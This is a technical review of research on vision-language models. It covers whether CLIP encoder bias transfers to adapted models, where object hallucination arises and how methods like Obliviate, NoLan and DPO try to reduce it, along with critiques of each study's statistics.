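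For unequal accuracy they used recall@5, the share of pictures for which the encoder ranks the correct caption among its top five. They rescaled the groups' recalls to add up to 1 and measured their distance from an even split with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ *p*ₐ log(*p*ₐ / *q*ₐ)

Here *p*ₐ is the rescaled recall for group *a*, and *q*ₐ is 1 divided by the number of groups. If recall is 80% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people, the rescaled values are 0.571 and 0.429. The KL divergence is then 0.571 × 0.134 − 0.429 × 0.154, or about 0.010. The pictures for this measure came from COCO and from PHASE, a set of 4,614 web photographs of people with labels for skin tone, gender, ethnicity and age.

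Neither score shows which group does better. Swapping the two recalls above still gives 0.010. Recalls of 40% and 30% also give 0.010, because only the ratio counts. An encoder that favours men and an adapted model that favours women could therefore look equally biased, so the team also compared the gaps between groups with their direction included.

### Twenty-eight correlations

The team started with 29 CLIP models that differ in architecture, amount of training data and training length. They kept only the ten with accuracy between 60% and 65%, to hold general ability roughly constant. The bias scores of these ten still varied.

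They joined each encoder to Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft. They froze both models and trained only the two-layer connector between them, first on captions for 558,000 pictures and then on visual questions and instructions. The data and settings were the same for all ten models.

The team then measured the bias of the adapted models in four ways:

- the KL divergence of accuracy on visual questions;
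- the KL divergence of a score for caption quality;
- how far the model's answers exaggerate the associations between groups and answers in the data;
- how much more easily a classifier can guess a person's group from the model's captions than from captions written by people.

Combining the measures with gender, skin tone and other attributes gave 28 rank correlations between the encoders' scores and the adapted models' scores. The strongest was 0.61, between ethnicity bias in the encoder and skin-tone bias in the adapted model. Its p-value was 0.06, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would occur about 6% of the time if the two were unrelated. Most of the 28 correlations were weak, and none had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

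The direction of the gaps didn't carry over consistently either. An encoder that did better on pictures of lighter-skinned people could end up in a model that answered questions about darker-skinned people more accurately. The results for gender and for captioning were similar.

### How much ten models can show

With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, a single test would detect it only about three times in ten. An observed correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.75. Each weak correlation, taken alone, therefore provides very little evidence for or against bias transfer.

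The 28 tests are more informative together than individually. If the true correlation were 0.5 in every case, we would expect about eight significant results. If there were no relationship at all, we would expect one or two by chance. None was significant. The tests reuse the same ten models, so they aren't 28 separate pieces of evidence, but they do make it unlikely that bias transfers moderately in all 28 cases. Weak transfer is still possible, as is moderate transfer in particular kinds of bias.

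Measurement error also makes a real correlation look weaker. Suppose encoder bias and adapted-model bias truly correlate at 0.8, but each score correlates at only 0.7 with the bias it is meant to measure. The expected correlation between the scores is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.39, which a study of ten models would usually fail to detect.

### A ranking that changes with the pictures

The other half of *From Global to Local* suggests that such errors are likely. The team divided the PHASE photographs into subsets that all 29 original encoders grouped together, and found five with at least 100 pictures. They then ranked the encoders by bias on each subset and compared these rankings with the ranking on the whole set.

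| Subset | Correlation with the overall ranking, gender bias | Correlation with the overall ranking, skin-tone bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked pictures | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Sports | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Guitars | −0.12 | not available |

Only the correlations for watermarked pictures were statistically significant. The encoder with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall was the most biased of all on pictures of guitars.

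The team concludes that a model's bias varies between regions of its embedding space, the space in which its image vectors lie. This is plausible because an encoder could associate men with guitars without associating them with sports. But some of the variation may be noise, since in a subset of 100 pictures split evenly between men and women, one picture changes the recall for one gender by two percentage points.

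Either explanation weakens the test of bias transfer. The team measured the encoders' bias partly on FairFace and PHASE, but measured the adapted models' bias on questions and captions about COCO pictures. If an encoder's rank depends this much on the choice of pictures, its rank on FairFace may be a poor guide to its rank on COCO. The correlation between the encoders' bias and the adapted models' bias could then be weak even if every encoder passed on its bias in full.

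### Did the ten models become alike?

The team attributes the weak correlations to the models converging. Phi-3 was frozen, so each connector had to translate its encoder's vectors into a form that Phi-3 could already use. They argue that with enough training, all ten connectors would produce similar vectors, which would lead to similar biases. The apparent variation between the adapted models would then be mostly noise. They compare this with Wang and Russakovsky's finding that enough new data brought classifiers to the same level of bias.

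To test the idea, the researchers used each model to calculate the similarity between every pair of PHASE pictures, then compared the resulting lists for every two models. Every pair of models was more alike in the connector outputs than in the original encoders. The mean similarity between lists rose from 0.940 to 0.994, and its standard deviation fell from 0.017 to 0.003.

The rise is consistent with convergence, but it could have another cause. The team used cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for any two lists of positive numbers that don't vary much. Suppose one model gives the three pairs formed by three pictures similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The models rank the pairs in opposite orders, yet the cosine similarity of the two lists is 0.96. If both connectors then move all the pictures closer together, so that the lists become 0.8, 0.85,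 0.9 and 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, the cosine similarity rises to 0.995, even though the rankings are still opposite. Subtracting each list's average before comparing the lists would show whether the models had converged.

The comparison also covers only the connector's output, not the model's answers. Even at 0.994, the vectors still differ, and those differences might affect how the model describes men and women. A more direct check would be to train several connectors for the same encoder from different random starting points. If the resulting models differed in bias as much as models with different encoders do, the choice of encoder would hardly matter.

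### The same source of training data

The choice of encoders may be a bigger limitation than their number. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 CLIP models that developers had trained on 26 datasets. They measured bias by checking whether the vectors for one group lie closer to pleasant words and pictures than the vectors for another group do. For a single word or picture *w*, the association is:

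*s*(*w*) = average similarity to pleasant items − average similarity to unpleasant items

The bias score is the difference between the two groups' average *s*, divided by the standard deviation of *s* across both groups. Ghate and colleagues compared men with women, young people with old people, and Black Americans with White Americans. They also compared flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons, where a strong difference is expected.

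The choice of training dataset predicted these scores best. Architecture, number of weights and dataset size had no significant effect. Models trained on LAION, a very large collection of captioned web pictures, scored 0.33 higher than models trained on Conceptual 12M, whose makers had replaced people's names with a generic "person" token. Models trained on DFN, a dataset that a neural network had filtered to raise accuracy, scored 0.61 higher.

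The 131 models include the 29 that the Osaka team started from, all of which were trained on English-language subsets of LAION. The ten encoders in the transfer experiment therefore had similar training data, the factor with the largest effect on bias, and differed mainly in factors that had no significant effect. Their bias scores still differed, but probably by less than if they had been trained on different datasets. Joining encoders trained on Conceptual 12M and on DFN to the same language model would be a stronger test.

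A higher figure for a dataset doesn't necessarily mean more harm to a disadvantaged group. The figures combine the tests on people with the tests on flowers and weapons, where the associations were strongest, so a high figure may partly reflect how well models trained on that dataset tell pleasant things from unpleasant ones. A high score on the gender test also means that women are closer than men to the pleasant items.

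### Using the encoder without further training

Many people use CLIP without adapting it at all, for example to search a collection of pictures. Here the encoder's bias shows up clearly in the results. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested two CLIP models and BLIP-2, a model that links an image encoder to a language model. In one of their experiments, they took 1,000 face pictures for each of six groups and did the following for every picture:

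1. They measured whether its vector was closer to 25 very positive words or to 25 very negative ones, each placed in a neutral sentence.
2. They had the model retrieve the 500 sentences that best matched the picture, from a set built on about 20,000 words.
3. They averaged how positive people had rated the words in those 500 sentences.

They then correlated the first result with the third across the pictures of each group. The average correlation was 0.81. It was between 0.78 and 0.91 in three related experiments, which searched for pictures instead of sentences or started from the group instead of the positive and negative words. Over all 114 analyses, including some baselines, the average was 0.83. Of the six groups, pictures of Black women had the most negative associations and pictures of Asian women the most positive.

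Some of this agreement is built into the method. Steps 1 and 2 both compare the same picture vector with sentence vectors, so a picture close to negative words will tend to retrieve them. Ghate and colleagues reply that this doesn't determine how strong the link is, since the strength varied between groups. In one experiment with BLIP-2, it was 0.86 for White women and 0.51 for Asian men. The link also tended to be stronger in the larger CLIP model than in the smaller one.

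This is compatible with the Osaka result because the two studies correlate different things. Ghate and colleagues compared pictures within one model, whereas the Osaka team compared ten models. Each model's associations could determine what it retrieves even if the models' ranking by overall bias doesn't predict their ranking after adaptation. The adapted models also had a trained connector and a language model between the encoder and the answer, and either could weaken an association or add a new one.

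### Earlier evidence of weak transfer

Two earlier studies took a more controlled approach than correlating existing models. They deliberately changed a base model's bias, then checked whether the adapted model changed as well.

In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) studied LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP, three model families that predate today's assistants. They trained each model for one more pass through captions, gradually replacing gendered words with neutral ones, so that "A woman walking her dog" became "A person walking their dog". They gave a control version the extra pass without the replacements. They then adapted the models to tasks such as answering questions about pictures and matching pictures with captions.

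Training on gender-neutral captions changed the base models. When Cabello and colleagues hid the word for a person in a caption, one version of LXMERT filled the gap with a gender-neutral word about 37% of the time, up from about 20%. But after adaptation, the effect on spurious associations was inconsistent. On one set of visual questions, the neutral captions reduced the exaggeration of gender associations in an ALBEF model and increased it in a BLIP model. When the researchers used gender-neutral captions to search for pictures, all the models returned about twice as many pictures of men as of women, regardless of how biased the base model had been.

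Pretraining on the neutral captions affected one of the two kinds of bias, unequal accuracy between groups. The gaps narrowed in most of the models on one set of visual questions and on matching pictures with captions. For one version of LXMERT, the largest gap shrank by 4.5 percentage points on that set of questions but grew by 0.4 on a second set. Most of these results come from a single training run per model, and Cabello and colleagues warn that fairness scores often fluctuate between runs.

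In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested RoBERTa, a text-only language model. They adapted it to two tasks: predicting a person's occupation from an online biography and detecting toxic comments. Before adaptation, they reduced or increased its bias with a debiasing method, added random noise to some of its weights, or replaced the pretrained weights with random ones.

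These changes made little difference to bias after adaptation. With any amount of debiasing, the adapted model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography with "he" as from one with "she". Even a model with no pretraining showed almost the same pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93.

Before any intervention, bias in the base model correlated with bias in the adapted model, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across the identity terms in the toxicity task. Steed and colleagues found that the fine-tuning data explained most of this correlation. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies for an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of correct predictions for women to those for men. Reducing RoBERTa's bias by as much as the debiasing method had for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. The biographies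 contain many of the same stereotypes as the web text used for pretraining.

Pretraining mattered more when they tried to correct the fine-tuning data. They deleted every comment that mentioned certain identity terms, such as "gay". A model without pretraining lost its earlier pattern of bias, but RoBERTa's pattern barely changed, with a correlation of 0.93 between before and after the deletion. RoBERTa still classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic. As with the image classifiers, nothing in the new data contradicted the old association. Balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies didn't help with RoBERTa either.

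### The language model that all ten shared

The Osaka experiment can't show whether bias comes from the language model, because all ten adapted models contained the same frozen copy of Phi-3. If Phi-3 associates nursing with women, all ten may do so too, and comparing them won't reveal that Phi-3 is the source. The Osaka researchers' own explanation gives a reason to suspect the language model. If every connector learns to fit its encoder to Phi-3, then Phi-3's associations should shape the answers whichever encoder supplies the picture. Cabello and colleagues left the study of models with a frozen language model to future work.

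Text-only evidence suggests that biases in a frozen language model reach its answers. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave four language models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which occupation the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male. They did this first from the probabilities the model gave to each continuation, and then from its answers to multiple-choice questions, with and without worked examples. The weights stayed fixed throughout. Within each model, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher.

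A high correlation here means the occupations kept their order, but the bias itself can still shrink. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22 to 10 percentage points when the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions. Further training to follow instructions also reduced the bias somewhat, but the correlation between the base and instruction-trained versions of Mistral and Falcon was above 0.98. Sivakumar and colleagues argue that earlier findings of weak transfer, including Steed and colleagues', came from smaller models of an older type and shouldn't be generalised to today's. But like Ghate and colleagues' retrieval study, theirs compares results within one model and doesn't swap the base model.

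*ModSCAN* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence from vision-language models. Three of them had to choose "male" or "female" to complete sentences such as "The person who climbs this mountain is a". With a blank white image, LLaVA-1.5 chose "male" 81% of the time and CogVLM, another open model, did so every time. The image showed no people, so the preference must have come mainly from the wording of the sentence. With pictures of mountains, again without people, LLaVA-1.5 chose "male" every time.

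The mountain was an extreme case. With a blank image, only four of the 14 sentences produced a gap of more than ten percentage points in LLaVA-1.5, and only one did in CogVLM. With pictures of objects and places such as cars and gyms, the counts rose to seven in LLaVA-1.5 and eleven in CogVLM. This test can't show whether the association between gyms and men lies in the encoder's vectors or in the language model. It also can't show whether the language model learned the association in its original training or later, alongside pictures, since Jiang and colleagues found gender stereotypes about nurses and housekeepers in LLaVA's caption data too.

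The evidence that a pretrained part is not to blame for the adapted model's bias is therefore strongest for the encoder. This evidence applies only when developers choose between CLIP encoders of similar accuracy that learned from similar data, and train a connector to a frozen language model. In that case, the encoders' overall bias scores poorly predict which adapted model will be fairer. The scores may matter more for encoders trained on very different datasets, and an encoder's associations clearly matter when people use it directly for search. A corresponding test of the language model would keep one encoder and swap in ten language models that differ in bias but not in general ability.

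## Models that report masked objects: where object hallucination arises

A model can report an absent fork because its encoder represented the image wrongly, or because its language model has learned to associate forks with plates of broccoli. The cause matters for adaptation because LoRA usually trains the inner layers of the language model and leaves the encoder and output layer unchanged. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem mainly to the output layer, which scores the possible next words. Its experiments show that a model can hold the information it needs and still answer wrongly, but they don't establish that the information is lost in the output layer. Later work found parts that contribute to hallucination much earlier in the network.

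### Hiding an object behind a black patch

Some of these researchers had also devised POPE. Their new test, POPEv2, uses 500 pictures from COCO's training set, which many vision-language models learn from. In each picture, they put a black rectangle over an object covering 5% to 25% of the area, and human annotators checked that the object was no longer visible. The researchers then asked models whether the object was in the original picture and whether it was in the masked one.

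LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "yes" for 95.4% of the visible objects but "no" for only 49.0% of the masked ones. Nine of the 11 models tested got less than 70% of the masked pictures right. Larger models were not better. In Alibaba's Qwen2-VL family, the 2-billion-parameter version got 94.2% of the masked pictures right, the 7-billion version 77.8% and the 72-billion version 64.2%.

One possible reason is that a larger language model more strongly associates a scene with the objects that usually appear in it. The 72-billion-parameter version also answered "yes" more often in general, but that can't explain the whole difference, since its overall accuracy was 79.4% and the smallest model's was 91.3%. Size made little difference in LLaVA-1.5, where the 13-billion-parameter version got 51.0% of the masked pictures right.

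Li and colleagues attribute the errors to what the models learned from their training pictures. LLaVA-1.5 had a higher F1 when they repeated the test with COCO pictures it hadn't trained on. When they asked it to caption pictures from its training data, it mentioned many absent objects, although the captions it had learned from contained almost none. This suggests that part of the fault arose during LLaVA's training on pictures, and not only from its language model's earlier training on text. In either case, the fault is already present when someone fine-tunes LLaVA further.

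Unlike an empty space, though, a black rectangle could be hiding an object. If a leash runs from someone's hand to the rectangle, it is reasonable to guess that a dog is behind it and answer "yes". LLaVA-1.5-7B does much better when nothing is hidden. Results in *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) imply that it correctly answers "no" for about 85% of the absent objects in POPE's adversarial questions. The two studies didn't use identical settings, but a gap this large suggests that POPEv2 partly measures guesses about hidden objects.

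### A probe for missing dogs

Li and colleagues used linear probes to find where object hallucination arises in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to test what information they contain. The researchers trained probes on 7,000 COCO pictures, half of them with dogs, to detect a dog from the vectors at several points in the model. They then tested the probes on 177 pictures in which they had masked a dog.

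Near the start of the language model, the probe on the image vectors was right about all 177 pictures. In the last layer it was right about 168 (94.92%), but the model's own answers were right for only 143 (80.79%). Only the output layer comes between the last layer and the answers, so Li and colleagues concluded that it was mainly responsible for the gap.

That conclusion assumes that the probe and the output layer receive the same input, but the probe averages the vectors at many positions, while the output layer receives only the vector at the last position in the text. Information about the dog could be present in the image vectors and never reach that last position, in which case the fault would lie in the layers that move information between positions. Also, none of the 177 test pictures shows a dog, so any probe that leans towards "no" will score well.

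More generally, a probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in a small LLaVA model. On pictures of animals with four or five legs, a probe on the last layer told the two apart 89% of the time, but the model's answers were right only 50% of the time, which is chance. On plain drawings of four or five rectangles, the probe was right every time and the model 66% of the time. Nobody expects a drawing to contain four rectangles, so most of that gap must come from something other than prior knowledge. The model may simply never have learned to turn this information into a count.

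Li and colleagues also looked at the scores the output layer gives to absent objects while the model writes a caption. For a picture with a remote control, a bed and a person, "TV" and "laptop" scored higher than objects that rarely appear with a remote control. This is good evidence of co-occurrence bias, the tendency to report an object because it often appears with another. But each score is the product of the output layer's weights and the vector that reaches it, so a high score for "laptop" could come from either the weights or the vector.

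### Unlearning the model's own inventions

Li and colleagues' remedy, Obliviate, trains only the output layer, which holds about 2% of the weights. It has four steps:

1. The model writes captions for pictures from its own training data.
2. A program compares the objects in these captions with those in the original captions, and picks out the invented ones.
3. The program cuts out the phrase around each invented object. It splits captions at commas, full stops and correctly named objects, so that the phrase contains no correct object.
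4. Further training makes these phrases less likely. At the same time, ordinary training on correct captions and other instructions preserves the model's general ability.

The method targets whole phrases because words such as "the room also contains a" invite the model to add an object. The training loss is:

loss = −log *p*(correct text) + α log *p*(invented phrases)

Training reduces the loss, which makes correct text more likely and invented phrases less likely. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the second term, which penalizes invented phrases, can dominate the loss unless its weight, α, is small. In tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an α of 0.02 worked better than 0.01. At 0.05, the model hallucinated in 49.8% of its captions, compared with 46.7% before unlearning, and sometimes repeated itself.

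The table shows results before and after training with Obliviate. The caption figures come from Object HalBench, which, much like CHAIR, counts objects that a caption mentions but the image doesn't contain. The rates of correct "yes" answers after training are calculated from the published shares of "yes" answers.

| Model | Correct "yes", visible objects | Correct "no", masked objects | Captions with a hallucinated object |
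|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% → 82.0% | 49.0% → 84.2% | 46.7% → 34.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% → 85.8% | 66.2% → 80.0% | 17.7% → 16.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% → 92.2% | 94.2% → 91.6% | 18.0% → 16.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% → 92.2% | 77.8% → 90.4% | 15.7% → 15.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% → 85.0% | 64.2% → 90.4% | 15.4% → 15.2% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B became much better at denying masked objects, but it also missed more visible ones. Overall, its accuracy rose from 72.2% to 83.1%. A standard model of yes-or-no decisions can help estimate how much of this gain came from better recognition and how much from answering "no" more often. It assumes that each picture gives some amount of evidence for the object, that this evidence follows one bell curve for visible objects and another of equal width for masked ones, and that LLaVA answers "yes" when the evidence is above some threshold. Under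 these assumptions, moving the threshold to the best place would have raised accuracy to about 80% without any improvement in recognition, so roughly two-thirds of the gain could come from answering "no" more often.

Obliviate can also shift a model towards "yes". Qwen2-VL-2B answered "no" slightly too often before training and answered "yes" more often afterwards. The method seems to bring the two answers closer to balance.

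The method greatly reduced hallucination in captions only for LLaVA-1.5. In the newer models in the table, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell by less than two percentage points, even where yes-or-no answers improved a lot. Someone adapting a recent model to write descriptions should therefore expect a much smaller improvement than the POPEv2 figures suggest.

On the original POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 rose from 77.6% to 84.5%. This was better than three methods that change only how output words are selected, and two preference-tuned versions of the model (trained to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones). Results for other kinds of error were mixed. On MME, a general test of perception, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's score rose from 115 to 153 out of 200 for colours and from 93 to 153 for reading text, but the 13-billion-parameter version's score for colours fell from 155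 to 142. On ROPE, which tests recognition of several objects at once, the 7-billion-parameter version's average rose only from 47.6 to 47.8.

These improvements don't show that hallucination begins in the output layer. A later part of a network can compensate for an earlier error, just as one can correct a scale that reads two kilos too high by subtracting two from every reading. As further evidence, Li and colleagues report that unlearning across all layers made LLaVA-NeXT-7B worse. Its F1 on POPEv2 fell from 81.9% to 80.4% after full fine-tuning and to 77.6% after LoRA with rank 8, but rose to 83.4% after Obliviate. They suggest that changing every layer disrupts how the model generates text. That is plausible, but pushing probabilities down is easy to overdo, and the best α may differ when more layers can change. Obliviate trains about six times as many weights as LoRA but took 10 GPU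 hours instead of 26, because its training signal doesn't have to pass back through the whole language model.

### Subtracting what the model would have said without the picture

Ren and colleagues attribute hallucination to the language model as a whole. One of their examples is a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs. When asked how many dwarfs there are, LLaVA-1.5-13B answers "seven" with or without the picture.

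They first tried to rule out the encoder as the source of hallucination. They took the POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and checked whether its CLIP encoder, used on its own, matched the picture with "A photo of a [object]". CLIP was right 83% of the time, and they concluded that the encoder detects objects well even when LLaVA fails. But their precision and recall figures imply that about 82% of these questions concerned objects that were present and that LLaVA had missed, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 82%. When the object was absent, which is where LLaVA had hallucinated, CLIP was right only about 15% of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the encoder isn't the source.

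In their second, more informative comparison, they used KL divergence to measure how much the picture changed the model's next-word probabilities for each question. The average was 1.20 for questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered correctly and 0.46 for those it got wrong, so the picture had less influence when the model erred. This could mean that the language prior outweighed the picture, but it would also happen if the encoder provided only weak evidence and left the model unsure.

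Their method, NoLan, requires no training. It runs the model twice for every word, with and without the picture, and adjusts the scores:

new score = score with picture + α (score with picture − score without picture)

Suppose "fork" scores 2.0 with the picture and 3.0 without it, while "spoon" scores 1.8 with the picture and 1.0 without it. The model would normally favour "fork". With α = 1, "fork" gets 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 and "spoon" gets 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so the model favours "spoon". A second version of NoLan makes α larger when the picture has little effect on the probabilities.

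On POPE's adversarial questions, this second version raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of correct "no" answers from about 85% to 91%, and its rate of correct "yes" answers from 73% to 76%. Both rates rose, so NoLan did more than make the model say "no". Some of the improvement may come from less randomness in how the model picks its answers. The ordinary model sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, so it sometimes gave the less likely one. Without the picture, LLaVA's answers to these questions were no better than chance. If the scores for "yes" and "no" are nearly equal without the picture, the formula roughly doubles the difference between the scores with the picture, which makes the model give the more likely answer more often. A baseline that always gives the most likely answer would show how much of the gain comes from removing the language prior.

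### Turning down parts of the network

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, intervened inside the network instead of reading from it. They studied five models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama 3.2 Vision. Each layer of a language model has an attention component, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward component, which transforms the vector at each position. Liu and colleagues measured what each component contributes, using 1,000 adversarial POPE questions for every model:

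1. They ran the model normally and stored the output of each component.
2. They ran it again with enough random noise in the image vectors to reduce its accuracy to chance.
3. They repeated the noisy run with one component's stored output put back, and measured how far this moved the model towards the correct answer.

They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions where it hallucinated. Some components had a larger effect when the model was right, and Liu and colleagues call these grounding components. Others, the hallucination components, had a larger effect when it hallucinated. Each model had between 6 and 30 of these, mostly in the early layers and near the two ends of the network.

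To test whether the hallucination components cause errors, the researchers multiplied the components' outputs by 0.25 or 0.5 while the models answered new questions. Hallucination fell by 40% in LLaVA-v1.6-7B and by 76% in Llama 3.2 Vision, with the other three models in between. Turning down the same number of randomly chosen components slightly increased hallucination on average, and switching off the grounding components reduced accuracy to chance.

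This is stronger evidence about causes than a probe can give, and it is hard to reconcile with a fault confined to the output layer. But LLaVA's 40% reduction was only a fall from 5% to 3%, or about four questions out of 200. Llama's false "yes" answers fell by 14 percentage points, which on balanced questions would raise accuracy by seven points if nothing else changed. Liu and colleagues instead describe a small drop in accuracy, which suggests that Llama also began to answer "no" about objects that were present. Part of the effect may again be a general shift towards "no".

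When a model hallucinated, even restoring the stored outputs of its grounding components tended to push it towards the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues infer that the language prior had changed what these components carry. But the method partly builds in this result, because the stored outputs came from a run that had ended in the wrong answer.

They also tried shifting activations along one direction at each of several points in the network. This reduced hallucination by 4.1 percentage points on average, compared with 7.4 for turning down whole components. In the hallucination components, the most important direction accounted for only 45% to 69% of the variation associated with hallucination. A rank-1 LoRA update is likewise limited to one direction, so it might correct only part of the fault even if it trained the right layers.

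The same intervention, with no further tuning, reduced errors about relations between objects by 36% to 47% in three of the five models. Errors about attributes such as colour fell noticeably in only two. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors about relations, like errors about objects, arise from language priors, while errors about attributes come from imprecise image features. If so, an adaptation that weakens language priors would do little for a model that gets colours wrong. Liu and colleagues don't present their intervention as ready for use.

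### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

POPE uses questions about objects that are merely likely to be present. Vo and colleagues tested what happens when a picture contradicts something the model has learned. They altered familiar images, for example by adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count the legs or stripes. They used neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

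They tested five leading models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, they averaged 17% accuracy and gave the familiar answer 76% of the time. The 17% includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing gives 50%. The average for the other six kinds of image was 11%, and for animals it was 2%.

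Several results suggest that prior knowledge is a cause. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the image lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. The background helps a model recognise the subject, and removing it raised accuracy to 38% and reduced the share of familiar answers to 35%. In the two open families that Vo and colleagues compared, larger models made this error more often. Qwen2.5-VL gave the familiar answer 53% of the time with 7 billion weights and 68% with 72 billion. This resembles the pattern for Qwen2-VL on masked objects, so a bigger base model may make the error worse.

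Telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised accuracy by just two points. Stronger prompting shows that prior knowledge is only part of the problem. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini labelled examples of animals with normal and abnormal numbers of legs, plus a hint that the animal in question had an unusual number. The model then gave the familiar answer, "four", 13% of the time, down from 97%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3% because most of its other answers were also wrong. The same prompt worked much better for GPT-4.1, whose accuracy rose from 10% to 61%.

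The models also made similar errors with patterns they couldn't have known beforehand. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or lines in each cell followed a rule, except in one cell. When asked about that cell, the models were right 22% of the time, and over half of their wrong answers were the number that fit the rule. The rest of a picture, as well as pretraining, can therefore create an expectation that overrides the evidence.

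Newer models have improved on some of these tests. GPT-5 reached 31% overall and 85% on altered chess positions, but only 5% on animals. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (July 2026) reported a similar weakness on a different set of altered pictures. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78% on the originals to 47% on the altered versions, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 71% to 47%. Most models' errors matched prior knowledge. Showing the original and altered pictures side by side partly helped many models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, so these figures may understate what the best models can do now.

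Specialised training seems to help more than size. Vo and colleagues tested three open models trained to point at objects. The models averaged 36% accuracy, and their share of familiar answers was less than half that of the five leading models. Moondream, with only two billion weights, counted the animals' legs correctly 74% of the time. Its counting function returns a list of locations and takes the list's length as the count, so the model never has to produce the number as a word. Molmo-72B, which can choose whether to point, was right about 90% of the animals when it pointed and 49% overall. This training didn't help with every kind of picture. Moondream answered under 2% of the questions about game boards correctly, and none of those about the patterned grids.

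## Preference tuning against hallucination: why the starting model limits the result

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. To reduce hallucination, developers use pairs in which the rejected answer contains more errors about the image. The most common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), includes a penalty for departing from the starting model. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that this penalty prevents DPO from ever teaching an answer to which the starting model gives a near-zero probability. However, the mathematics of DPO implies that such an answer is only harder to learn, and that learning is impossible only when the probability is exactly zero.

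### Reward minus a penalty

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed the method for text-only language models. They began with an older objective, in which training looks for the model that maximises:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The reward is a number for how good an answer is. The *reference model* is a frozen copy of the model made before preference tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty keeps the model's answers varied and stops the model from drifting towards answers for which the reward is unreliable.

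The best solution to this objective has a simple form:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / *Z*

*Z* is a constant for each question that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two answers to the same question:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference / β)

Suppose a picture shows broccoli and no fork, but a model is ten times as likely to write "broccoli and a fork" as "broccoli" alone. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.23 for the correct caption multiplies its odds by exp(2.3), or about 10, which makes the two captions about equally likely. An advantage of 0.5 would make the correct caption about 15 times as likely as the other.

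DPO doesn't need a separate model to calculate rewards. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward through the old and new probabilities. For each pair, this gives a margin:

margin = β × [log(new / old probability of the preferred answer) − log(new / old probability of the rejected answer)]

The loss is −log σ(margin), where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The margin starts at 0 because the two models are initially identical. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a strength proportional to σ(−margin), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows.

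The margin measures only the change from the reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if the reference model gives the wrong answer a higher probability, DPO has to overcome that initial gap. In the broccoli example, a margin of 0.1 would improve the odds of the correct answer only from 1 to 10 to about 2.7 to 10, so the model would still usually add the fork. The loss can also fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

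### Where the pairs come from

Yang and colleagues sort earlier methods for vision-language models into three classes:

- *Injected errors.* HALVA and POVID start from a correct answer and insert mistakes to create the rejected one. The model might never make those mistakes, so training can leave its own hallucinations untouched.
- *Corrected errors.* In RLHF-V and HA-DPO, the model answers, and then people or a stronger AI model correct it. The mistakes are real, but the model may be very unlikely to produce the corrected text.
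- *Self-generated pairs.* In RLAIF-V, the model writes both answers and another model picks the one with fewer hallucinations. Both answers are likely under the reference model, but the preferred one can also contain hallucinations, and training does little about an error that appears in both.

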